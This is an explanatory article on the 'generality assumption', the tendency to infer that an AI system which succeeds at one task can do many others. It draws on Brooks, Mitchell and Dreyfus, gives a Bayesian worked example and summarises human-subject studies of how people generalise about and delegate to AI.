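# The Generality Assumption: Why People Expect a System That Does One Task to Do Many

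## What is the generality assumption?

The generality assumption is the inference that a machine that succeeds at one task can also do others, or that its success is progress toward general intelligence. People mostly make this inference without noticing. Suppose a program correctly captions a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy". A person who wrote that caption would know what a baby is, roughly how big one is and that it needs feeding, so it is natural to assume the program knows these things too.

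The example comes from *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at MIT until 2007. Brooks acknowledged that captioning software had just become good, far better than specialists had expected five years earlier, and then described what it lacked. The program gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but had no rule against assigning pixels at opposite edges of the picture to the same baby. It responded to patches that looked like eyes or feet regardless of their relative positions, so it could mistake a collage of scrambled baby parts for a baby. A person would see at once that it was a collage. The program's output was also no use to a robot that had to pick the baby up or change its diaper.

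In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance, which is doing one task well, from competence, which is the wider ability that a person who does it well would have. He explains that people infer competence from performance because the inference usually works with other people. For example, a visitor to a foreign city who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger expects the stranger to know how to pay on the bus too. In the version published by MIT Technology Review, he also gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the photograph can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether a person can eat it and whether a three-month-old can play. The captioning programs of 2017 could answer none of these questions because they could only caption photographs.

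Brooks (2024), in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, made the observation the first of his laws. People who watch an AI system perform a task "immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related", and the estimate is usually far too high. Psychologists have tested the claim that people make such estimates. The claim that the estimates are too high depends on what machines can do, so it can go out of date. Brooks's example was the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which he said in 2024 could not reason at all. That judgment has not held up. The Frisbee list is also out of date, because a current chatbot can caption the photograph and then answer every question on the list. Someone who watches it write the caption and assumes it can also say whether a baby can play Frisbee is making the generality assumption, and is right.

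So the assumption can be right or wrong, depending on what kind of system did the task and how it became able to do it.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A narrow system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as captioning photographs or playing chess. People use a general-purpose model for many different tasks. For example, the same chatbot drafts letters, writes code and explains tax forms.

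Most systems of both kinds are now neural networks, which get their abilities from training. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) explains how these networks work. A network consists of a very large number of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a fixed range. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct output, traces the error back through the layers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The algorithm repeats this on a great many examples.

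The result of training depends heavily on the examples and on what counts as the right output. A captioning program trains on photographs with captions that people have written. A large language model trains on text, and the right output is the next word. Because people write about nearly everything, a model that predicts the next word well has been trained on text about nearly every subject, though nobody chose captioning or tax law as a task for it to learn. Developers then usually add fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that starts from the trained network and uses a smaller set of examples. This can turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, or fit it to one job, such as summarising medical notes.

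The line between the two kinds is therefore not sharp, but a practical test is how much work a second task takes. In his 2017 essay, Brooks observed that machine learning then needed special code, special training data and a custom learning structure for each new problem. A system with those requirements is narrow, because the second task takes about as much work as the first. If a user can describe the second task and get a usable result, the system is not narrow.

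Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and it is often named after an ability. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists several from language research, including the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best systems had beaten the scores recorded for human test-takers, typically paid online workers, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objects that these benchmarks test only very limited versions of the abilities they are named after. Systems can also score well on many of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the answers, without the skill the test is meant to measure. A reader who takes the name "reading comprehension" at face value is making the generality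 assumption.

### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell's paper describes four fallacies in thinking about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any progress on a single task is also progress toward general intelligence. She cites cases in which people talked as if this were true. Commentators saw the chess computer Deep Blue as the beginning of a revolution in AI, IBM presented Watson as the first step toward a new kind of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence".

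The criticism is much older than any of these systems and goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s and had been drawn to the idea himself. In *Mechanical Translation*, his opening address to the first conference on the subject, Bar-Hillel (1952) pointed out that machines could now solve in a split second certain systems of differential equations that had until recently required a gifted and highly trained human brain. He asked whether computers could not also take over other operations that had been the privilege of intelligent minds. A decade later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) traced his whole field to this line of thought. Success at calculation had led people to look for other work that requires intelligence, and they had hit upon translation. The early results came fast, but by 1962 he belonged to a growing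 minority who thought the work had reached an impasse.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) accused AI research in general of what Bar-Hillel had called the "fallacy of the successful first step". His most detailed case is STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT cut each sentence at cue words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknown quantities, and tried to form equations that it could solve. If that failed, it cut the sentences up differently and tried again. The method worked because the pieces of an algebra problem, unlike those of ordinary talk, are guaranteed to fit together into soluble equations. Bobrow was frank about the program's limits. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", it multiplied "number of" by "I went to the movies". He defined "understanding"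 to mean answering questions put in a restricted subset of English. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, then wrote in *Scientific American* that STUDENT "understands English". Bobrow himself called the program a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language, but five years later Dreyfus could find no second step.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus meant slightly different things by the fallacy. In remarks on a 1966 meeting, which Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel complained that researchers treated the work remaining after a first success as a technical exercise. He thought that getting a computer to do something a little, when it could not do it at all before, was a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the thing well. Dreyfus thought this too generous. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same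 sort would reach the goal, and that the programs of the 1960s might equally have been steps in the opposite direction. In a comparison that Mitchell repeats, his brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Everyone now knows that climbing trees has nothing to do with building rockets, but in 1972 nobody knew which AI methods were like climbing trees and which were like early rockets, and Dreyfus guessed wrong about at least one. In a note he calls enthusiasm for perceptrons, the early neural networks of Frank Rosenblatt, a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy (though elsewhere he leaves open that a sufficiently complex network might learn). Brooks counts Rosenblatt's work among the sources of the units at the core of current networks, including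 language models. Backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure used in training today, took thirty years to lead to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Brooks recalls that many researchers along the way were sure it had no future, and adds that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. GPT-3, which is on Mitchell's list of supposed first steps, now looks like a real one, because today's general-purpose models descend from it and its relatives.

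The argument that Dreyfus attacked was still weak. Enthusiasts like Toffler had no good reason in 1970 to expect perceptrons to lead where they did, and most of the other methods that people greeted the same way did not get there. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written in spring 2023, Brooks lists about thirty technologies, from search algorithms through fuzzy logic to Watson, that he remembers people taking as signs that human-level AI was coming. He then wonders whether so many false alarms have made him too quick to dismiss the latest one. His worry is fair, because a long run of failed first steps justifies low expectations for the next one but is no help in predicting which will be the exception.

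### Conclusions that people run together

Brooks and Mitchell object to different conclusions. The observer in Brooks's examples concludes that the system can do other tasks. The people Mitchell quotes conclude that the field is closer to general intelligence. Both conclusions often rest on a belief, rarely stated, that only a system with general intelligence could do the task.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The captioning program of 2014 could only write captions, as Brooks described. Yet the field had advanced, because deep learning, the method behind the program, went on to produce general-purpose models. An observer could be wrong that the program knew about babies and still correctly predict that more general systems would follow, although the caption alone gave little reason to expect them.

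Sceptics believe that a task requires general intelligence as often as enthusiasts do. Bar-Hillel based his pessimism about machine translation on this belief. An expert reading the words "slow neutrons and protons" can usually tell from background knowledge of physics whether the protons are slow too. Bar-Hillel thought a computer could not conceivably have any counterpart of such knowledge, and he called fully automatic translation of good quality "wholly utopian". In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, in a paper arguing that general intelligence was still far off. Either translation needed much less general intelligence than Bar-Hillel supposed, or a much smaller stock of background knowledge was enough.

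Researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it would take a complete AI. Brooks, who warns against reading too much into a single success, applies the term to the rare events that make systems fail in the open world. His main example is driving, where people use abilities that have nothing to do with driving to handle odd events, such as a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam blowing in the wind. A car without such abilities needs separate training for each of a huge number of oddities.

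The evidence on driving is mixed. Waymo runs taxis with no driver on board in several American cities, so a narrow system appears to be doing the job. But people still help the cars remotely, and Brooks describes what happened when they couldn't keep up during a power cut on 20 December 2025, which put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm. Waymo says the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the general ability came from the cars and how much from the staff.

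### What could support the inference

People defend the generality assumption with claims like "abilities go together", which can mean several largely unrelated things.

The generality assumption can mean that abilities correlate across agents: those who do well at one task tend to do well at others. This correlation is a property of a population, so nobody can observe it in a single system. It supports a guess about a new individual only if that individual resembles the population. A visitor can guess that a stranger who gives good directions is competent at other things because the visitor has met or heard of many other people. The captioning program didn't belong to that population, so no amount of data about people could have shown whether it could answer questions about Frisbees.

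It can also mean transfer, in which learning one task makes the same system better at another over time. Transfer matters most for the claim that the field is closer to general intelligence, because when transfer is strong, work on one task improves performance on tasks that nobody worked on. Abilities can be correlated across systems without transfer. For example, computers that sort a list quickly also tend to compress a video quickly because both tasks depend on the processor, even though no computer got faster at one by practising the other.

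Generality can also mean only that one system covers many tasks, for whatever reason. In his 2017 essay, Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it give light, play music, take photographs and do sums, and might well ask whether it can also turn lead into gold. Brooks uses the story to warn about technology that looks like magic, but it also illustrates this kind of generality. A phone does many things because many people wrote software for it, one application at a time. That range is useful, but it gives very little guidance about whether the phone can do a task for which nobody has written an application.

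### How much one success should count

A calculation shows when success at one task is evidence of wider ability. Suppose a system is either general or narrow. A general system succeeds at any task with probability 0.8. A narrow one succeeds with probability 0.9 at the task its makers built it for and 0.05 at anything else. Before seeing the system do anything, an observer puts the chance that it is general at 0.2. Assume also that, given the system's type, success at one task is independent of success at the next.

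The chance that the system will succeed at a new task that no narrow system was designed to do starts at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

Now the system captions a photograph correctly, and captioning is just the kind of task for which people build narrow systems. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is general becomes the probability of "general, and succeeded" divided by the total probability of success:

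(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 0.18

The chance of success at a new task is then 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.05, or about 0.19. The caption has made almost no difference, and the small difference is downward, because the specialist was slightly more likely to get the caption right. Suppose instead that the system succeeds at a task for which nobody prepared it. A narrow system would have managed that only one time in twenty:

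(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

| What the observer has seen | Chance that the system is general | Chance of success at a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Success at a task for which people build narrow systems | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Success at a task for which nobody prepared it | 0.80 | 0.65 |

How strongly a success suggests that a system is general depends on how likely a general system was to succeed compared with a narrow one, not on how well the system performed. The probabilities are 0.8 for a general system and 0.9 for a narrow one in the first case, and 0.8 and 0.05 in the second.

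The same numbers help show where people disagree. Someone who believes that only a system with general intelligence could do the task would replace the example's 0.9 with 0. A success would then prove that the system is general, and the chance of success at a new task would rise to 0.8. Anyone who shared Bar-Hillel's 1962 opinion of translation would have had to interpret the first good machine translator this way.

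Brooks's complaint is about the starting probability of "general". For people it is close to 1, because nearly everyone who can caption a photograph can also do many other things. If it starts at 0.99, the chance of success at a new task is about 0.79 both before and after the caption. The observer was already confident, and the caption only prompted them to apply that confidence to a machine.

Real systems do not come in just two types, and with a general-purpose model it is often unclear whether anyone prepared it for a given task, since its training text may contain the test items or something close to them. This doubt makes a success much weaker evidence that the system can do other tasks. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the task is one a narrow system's makers would have prepared it for, a success raises the estimated chance of success at a new task only from 0.20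 to 0.27. If the observer were sure that the task was not one of these, the estimate would rise to 0.65.

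## Do people make this assumption about machines?

Brooks's first law of AI describes how people react to machines, and experiments by several research groups since 2023 mostly support it. People who see an AI system do one task change their minds about what else it can do, but mostly for tasks that seem to them related to the first. They also generalise from its mistakes, which can make them trust it too little.

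### One general ability or several separate ones

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared what people expect of an AI with what they expect of a person. In January 2023 they recruited 203 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the worker estimated how many questions they and another agent had each got right. For half of the workers this agent was a person with a name such as Anna or Felix, and for the other half it was an AI system. Only two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

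The researchers used the five best and five worst scorers from a trial run as their human agents. They then picked language models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of these people. The AI was therefore about as uneven across topics as the people were, so workers had no good reason to expect a different pattern from it.

Workers who saw no scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 16 sets, workers still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

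To test whether workers believed that an AI's abilities go together, rather than just thinking highly of AI, Kelly and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the estimates. In one, the agent had a single ability, and in the other it had a separate ability for each topic. The second model predicted workers' later estimates better for both AI and people, so workers did notice that an agent was stronger on some topics than others. But the four perceived abilities correlated much more strongly for AI than for people, although the true correlations were similar. A worker who thought the AI was good at art history tended to think it was good at maths too, and workers made this connection less often about a person.

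Such a correlation could arise simply because workers disagreed more about AI in general than about people in general. But that doesn't explain as easily how the estimates changed. After the first round, workers who judged one of the less accurate AIs lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games had already been too low. They seem to have treated bad results on some topics as evidence about all of them.

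Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Their study is the most direct evidence for the generality assumption because it compared AI with people whose abilities had nearly the same pattern. It covered only a small range of tasks, though. Workers guessed whether an agent that knew about cities also knew about video games, but not whether an agent that answers trivia could plan a trip.

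### Which tasks people connect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured when people generalise. They defined a "human generalization function", which takes a question and a model's answer to it and gives a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

To measure it, they asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

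In a pilot with randomly paired questions, respondents usually kept their original estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

People's judgements were regular enough for a program, BERT, to learn. BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether the model's answer to one question would change people's estimates for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule that used only whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's estimates for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their estimates for basic arithmetic.

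People's inferences from one task to another don't always hold for machines. Respondents who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also made a mistake that a person would be very unlikely to make. It worked out where one player ended up after some position swaps on a soccer team, then failed an almost identical question about another player.

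Vafa and colleagues did not ask how observers generalise about people, so their data can't show whether observers generalise more about machines. They did find that the assumption has a limit, since seeing a system succeed at one task usually raises expectations only for tasks in the same area.

### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

People also have ideas about which tasks are harder, based on their experience with other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when observers apply these ideas to AI.

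The starting point is a model of how people judge other people, called the ability model. In this model, each person has one level of ability in a subject, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose a strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. The strong pupil is three times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 2%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Solving a hard problem is therefore good evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is good evidence of low ability.

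This is a sensible way to judge pupils, and standardised tests use models of the same form. The trouble starts when an observer assumes that a machine finds the same things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ ranges from 0, for an observer who does not project human difficulty onto the machine at all, to 1, for an observer who assumes that tasks are as hard for the machine as they are for people.

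To test for projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor predictor of their difficulty for the model. They gave ChatGPT (version 3.5, from August 2023) 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It missed about one in five of both the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

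In one study, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT had done on some problems, and 222 others predicted how a random test-taker had done. When 10% more people failed a problem, predictions fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved roughly 80% at every difficulty level.

Observers relied on human difficulty about half as much when predicting the machine's performance as when predicting a person's. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that workers who thought they had done badly on a set expected less of another person on that set, but about the same of the AI. Part of the difference may only reflect a higher opinion of ChatGPT's maths. The most optimistic tenth of the people who judged human test-takers lowered their predictions by just 3.5 points, close to the figure for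 ChatGPT.

Participants also saw ChatGPT get one problem right or wrong, then revised their prediction of how it would do on another. As the ability model implies, a success raised predictions more if the problem was one people find hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was one people find easy. The problem's difficulty affected predictions about twice as much after a success as after a failure.

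Human difficulty is a reasonable first guide to ChatGPT's performance for someone who knows nothing about how it works, and Dreyfuss and Raux attribute projection to limited information rather than plain bias. They also note that the flat pattern comes from an older model. The experiment shows that people rely on human difficulty even when it does not predict ChatGPT's performance.

### Beliefs that carry over between unrelated tasks

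In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) looked for generalisation between tasks that, unlike school maths problems, have little in common. They had 240 American adults use what looked like one AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. No AI was running; the researchers had scripted the answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

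Each participant did ten trials of each task in random order, for a total of 7,200 trials across all participants. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

If one participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. For example, someone who finished the grammar task believing the assistant was right 80% of the time would start the travel task with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished believing it was right 30% of the time.

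Participants also started a task with higher estimates if the AI had been more accurate in the previous one. Trusting people may give high estimates for everything, which could explain the earlier result, but it is unlikely to explain this one because the previous task was chosen at random. Once the researchers controlled for what participants believed about the AI at the end of the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task made no further difference. So the previous task seems to have affected the new estimates by changing people's opinion of the AI.

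Someone who is unsure whether a system is general or narrow should give its record on one task some weight when judging it on the next, as the calculation with general and narrow systems showed. Participants were in this position, because they were using one assistant and did not know how it was built. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. The experiment shows that people make the generality assumption, but not that a carryover of 3 to 4 points is too much.

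Participants were also slow to correct mistaken starting estimates, changing them after each answer by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Higher estimates of the AI's accuracy led participants to let it answer more often.

### When one silly mistake counts against everything

The same reasoning applies to failure. If an observer ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans, they will expect a machine that fails at an easy task to fail at every harder one.

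Vafa and colleagues found that people changed their minds more often after a model's mistakes than after its successes. When BERT simulated people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average chance of someone revising their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers had deliberately collected pairs likely to change people's minds, but the difference between them matches the pattern in the survey. For example, if a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people are unlikely to think any better of its chances on a difficult chemistry question, but they are more likely to change their estimate if it gets the colour question wrong.

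Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect on potential users of Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

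The researchers recruited 905 parents and expectant parents and showed each of them five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as understandable misreadings. The other group saw stranger answers to equivalent questions, though parents had rated these answers as equally useless.

Estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell in both groups, but the fall was 80% larger among people who saw the strange mistakes. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of the group that saw understandable mistakes and 39% of the group that saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is only about 15 people against 6, so the result for real use is much less certain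 than the result for trust. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which answers most questions well, so the difference came from how human its mistakes looked rather than how often it makes them.

Distrust of one machine can also spread to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms, which Richardson and colleagues call a "one bad apple" effect. Biswas and colleagues also describe work by Manoli and colleagues in which people who watched one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general. The effect was weaker when people watched a human behave harmfully and extended their distrust to other humans. Generalising from one machine to a whole category is a bigger leap than generalising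 from one task to another.

The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in judging models. Anthropomorphism is reading human qualities into a model's output too easily, and anthropocentric bias is dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a human way. Its example of anthropocentric bias involves a test of whether a model can follow a story about someone's false belief. A model without fine-tuning may fail because it can't answer in the required format, yet the probabilities it gives to the possible endings may show that it can follow the story.

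### Using a machine for everything or for nothing

These beliefs matter most when someone decides which work to give to a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that, in their model, a person who projects fully (λ = 1) ends up using AI either for every task or for none, even when splitting the work would be best.

Imagine a manager who has an easy task and a hard one, and who knows how good the human workers are. The manager tries AI on the hard task only, and it beats the workers. In the ability model, this means the AI has more ability than they do and must also be better at the easy task, so the manager gives it both. If the AI had done worse than the workers, the manager would have used it for neither task, by the same reasoning. Splitting the work between AI and people therefore never lasts. Using no AI can last forever, because a manager who never tries it gets no evidence that could correct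 a low opinion of it.

The researchers then ran an experiment, in August 2024, in which the best choice was to split the work between people and an AI. People solved 78% of the easy maths problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. They then chose who would do ten easy and ten hard problems. Giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

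Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with the same AI, described as a "black box" without any human reference. Of the participants who worked with Morgan, 34% handed over all the problems and 55% split the work correctly. With the black box, the figures were 15% and 73%.

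Most people did not behave as the theorem describes, even when the AI looked human. The theorem covers people who project fully, and most participants evidently learned from practice that the AI's strengths differed from a person's. A large minority did not learn this in 60 tries, although the mistake led to only about one more wrong answer in twenty.

The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and came from the researchers' second attempt. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who split the work correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the second attempt the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone would make them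 hand over less work, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

A model that can do more may still serve its users worse, if it misleads them about what it can't do. Vafa and colleagues show this with a small change to the usual way of scoring a model. In real use, unlike on a benchmark, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do:

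performance in use = sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x)

Here h(x | f) is the share of people's use of model f that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. A better model answers more questions correctly, but h can change too.

For example, suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier and find easier. Users of the first model soon discover its limits and only give it arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus and give it all their maths. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, although it can do everything the first model can.

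The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models, from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the model's actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the estimated beliefs matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it would be right, a wrong answer matters 99 times as much as a right one. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392.

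The reversal in these numbers is small. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that a model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would be a little over 60% confident in those answers, and the two models differ by only one or two percentage points. The comparison also relies on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not on observations of users choosing tasks for GPT-4. It shows that people found GPT-4's mistakes at least as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models, but not that users in general would be better off with Alpaca.

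Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, a worker with limited time can put more effort into each project or finish more projects. A larger AI makes each project more likely to succeed with the same effort, so a worker who knows how good the AI is can spend less time on each project and get more done. A worker who overestimates the AI spends too little time on each project, and over some range of sizes a larger AI then lowers their combined output. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from a larger one, but more slowly. If real workers behave like this, which Qi and Wang did not test, trusting a machine too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little.

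### Consultants who used GPT-4

The best-known evidence from professionals comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) ran with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. It began to circulate as a working paper in September 2023. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) says hardly any rigorous field evidence existed at that time on how AI affected professional work. A journal published the final version in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023.

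About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such tasks well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the others.

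The other consultants had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance, but both did clearly worse than the group without AI.

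The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study could not easily tell which of the two tasks suited GPT-4, because both were ordinary consulting work and seemed about equally hard. The researchers call the uneven boundary between tasks that suit the model and tasks that don't a "jagged technological frontier". Their result fits the generality assumption, since a person who can plan a product launch can usually analyse a brand too.

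The experiment is weaker evidence for the assumption than people often suppose, because it measured what people lose when they rely on AI for the wrong task, not why they rely on it. No consultant did both tasks, so those who chose the wrong brand had not first seen GPT-4 succeed at the shoe task. They may have relied on its reputation or their own earlier experience with it, or believed the answer because it read well. Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

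### Older models, experts and researchers

Most of these experiments used AI that is now out of date, and one used no AI at all.

| Study | Who judged the AI | What the AI was |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 203 online workers | Question-answering models from early 2023 or before |
| Vafa and colleagues | Online respondents | An unnamed language model, with later tests on eight models up to GPT-4 |
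| Dreyfuss and Raux, maths | Online participants | ChatGPT 3.5 from August 2023 |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | 905 parents and expectant parents | Dewey, using conversations from 2023 and 2024 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 from April 2023 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 240 online participants | Scripted answers |

The age of the models matters most for findings that people misjudged them. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than ChatGPT did in 2023, so someone who expects a chatbot to solve 90% of easy problems no longer expects too much, and someone who expects it to solve only 65% of hard ones is now further from the truth. The finding that people rank tasks for a machine by how hard they are for humans depends less on the model, because it is about the people judging. However, Vafa and colleagues warn that people may generalise differently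 as they get to know language models better.

None of these studies had experts judge a current model across several tasks. The closest evidence on expert users covers only programming. Qi and Wang describe a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Their expertise did not prevent this misjudgement, but the trial did not test whether they had generalised from some programming tasks to others.

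More recent work on ordinary users also suggests that experience corrects expectations only weakly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how well they could recreate a target image with a chatbot's help, both before and after they tried it. It concludes that users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance.

Researchers who study AI can make the generality assumption too. Some use language models to simulate human participants in experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model answers like a human on one task, researchers may expect it to do so on related tasks. A person who can define "metaphor" can normally recognise one, but a language model may define the term correctly and then do badly at identifying texts that contain metaphors.

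## Why do people make it, and is it sound about other people?

People judge machines after a lifetime of judging other people, and the generality assumption is usually right about people. A century of mental testing supports it, though experiments on training show that it has limits.

### Mental tests and the general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman set out to measure whether people who are good at one thing are good at others. He did part of the work at a preparatory school, where he took each boy's rank in his subjects from the school's own examinations. He also played the boys pairs of tones and had them write down which was higher. Then he calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the boys in the same order, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other. ("English" here includes history, geography and other lessons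 taught in English.)

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

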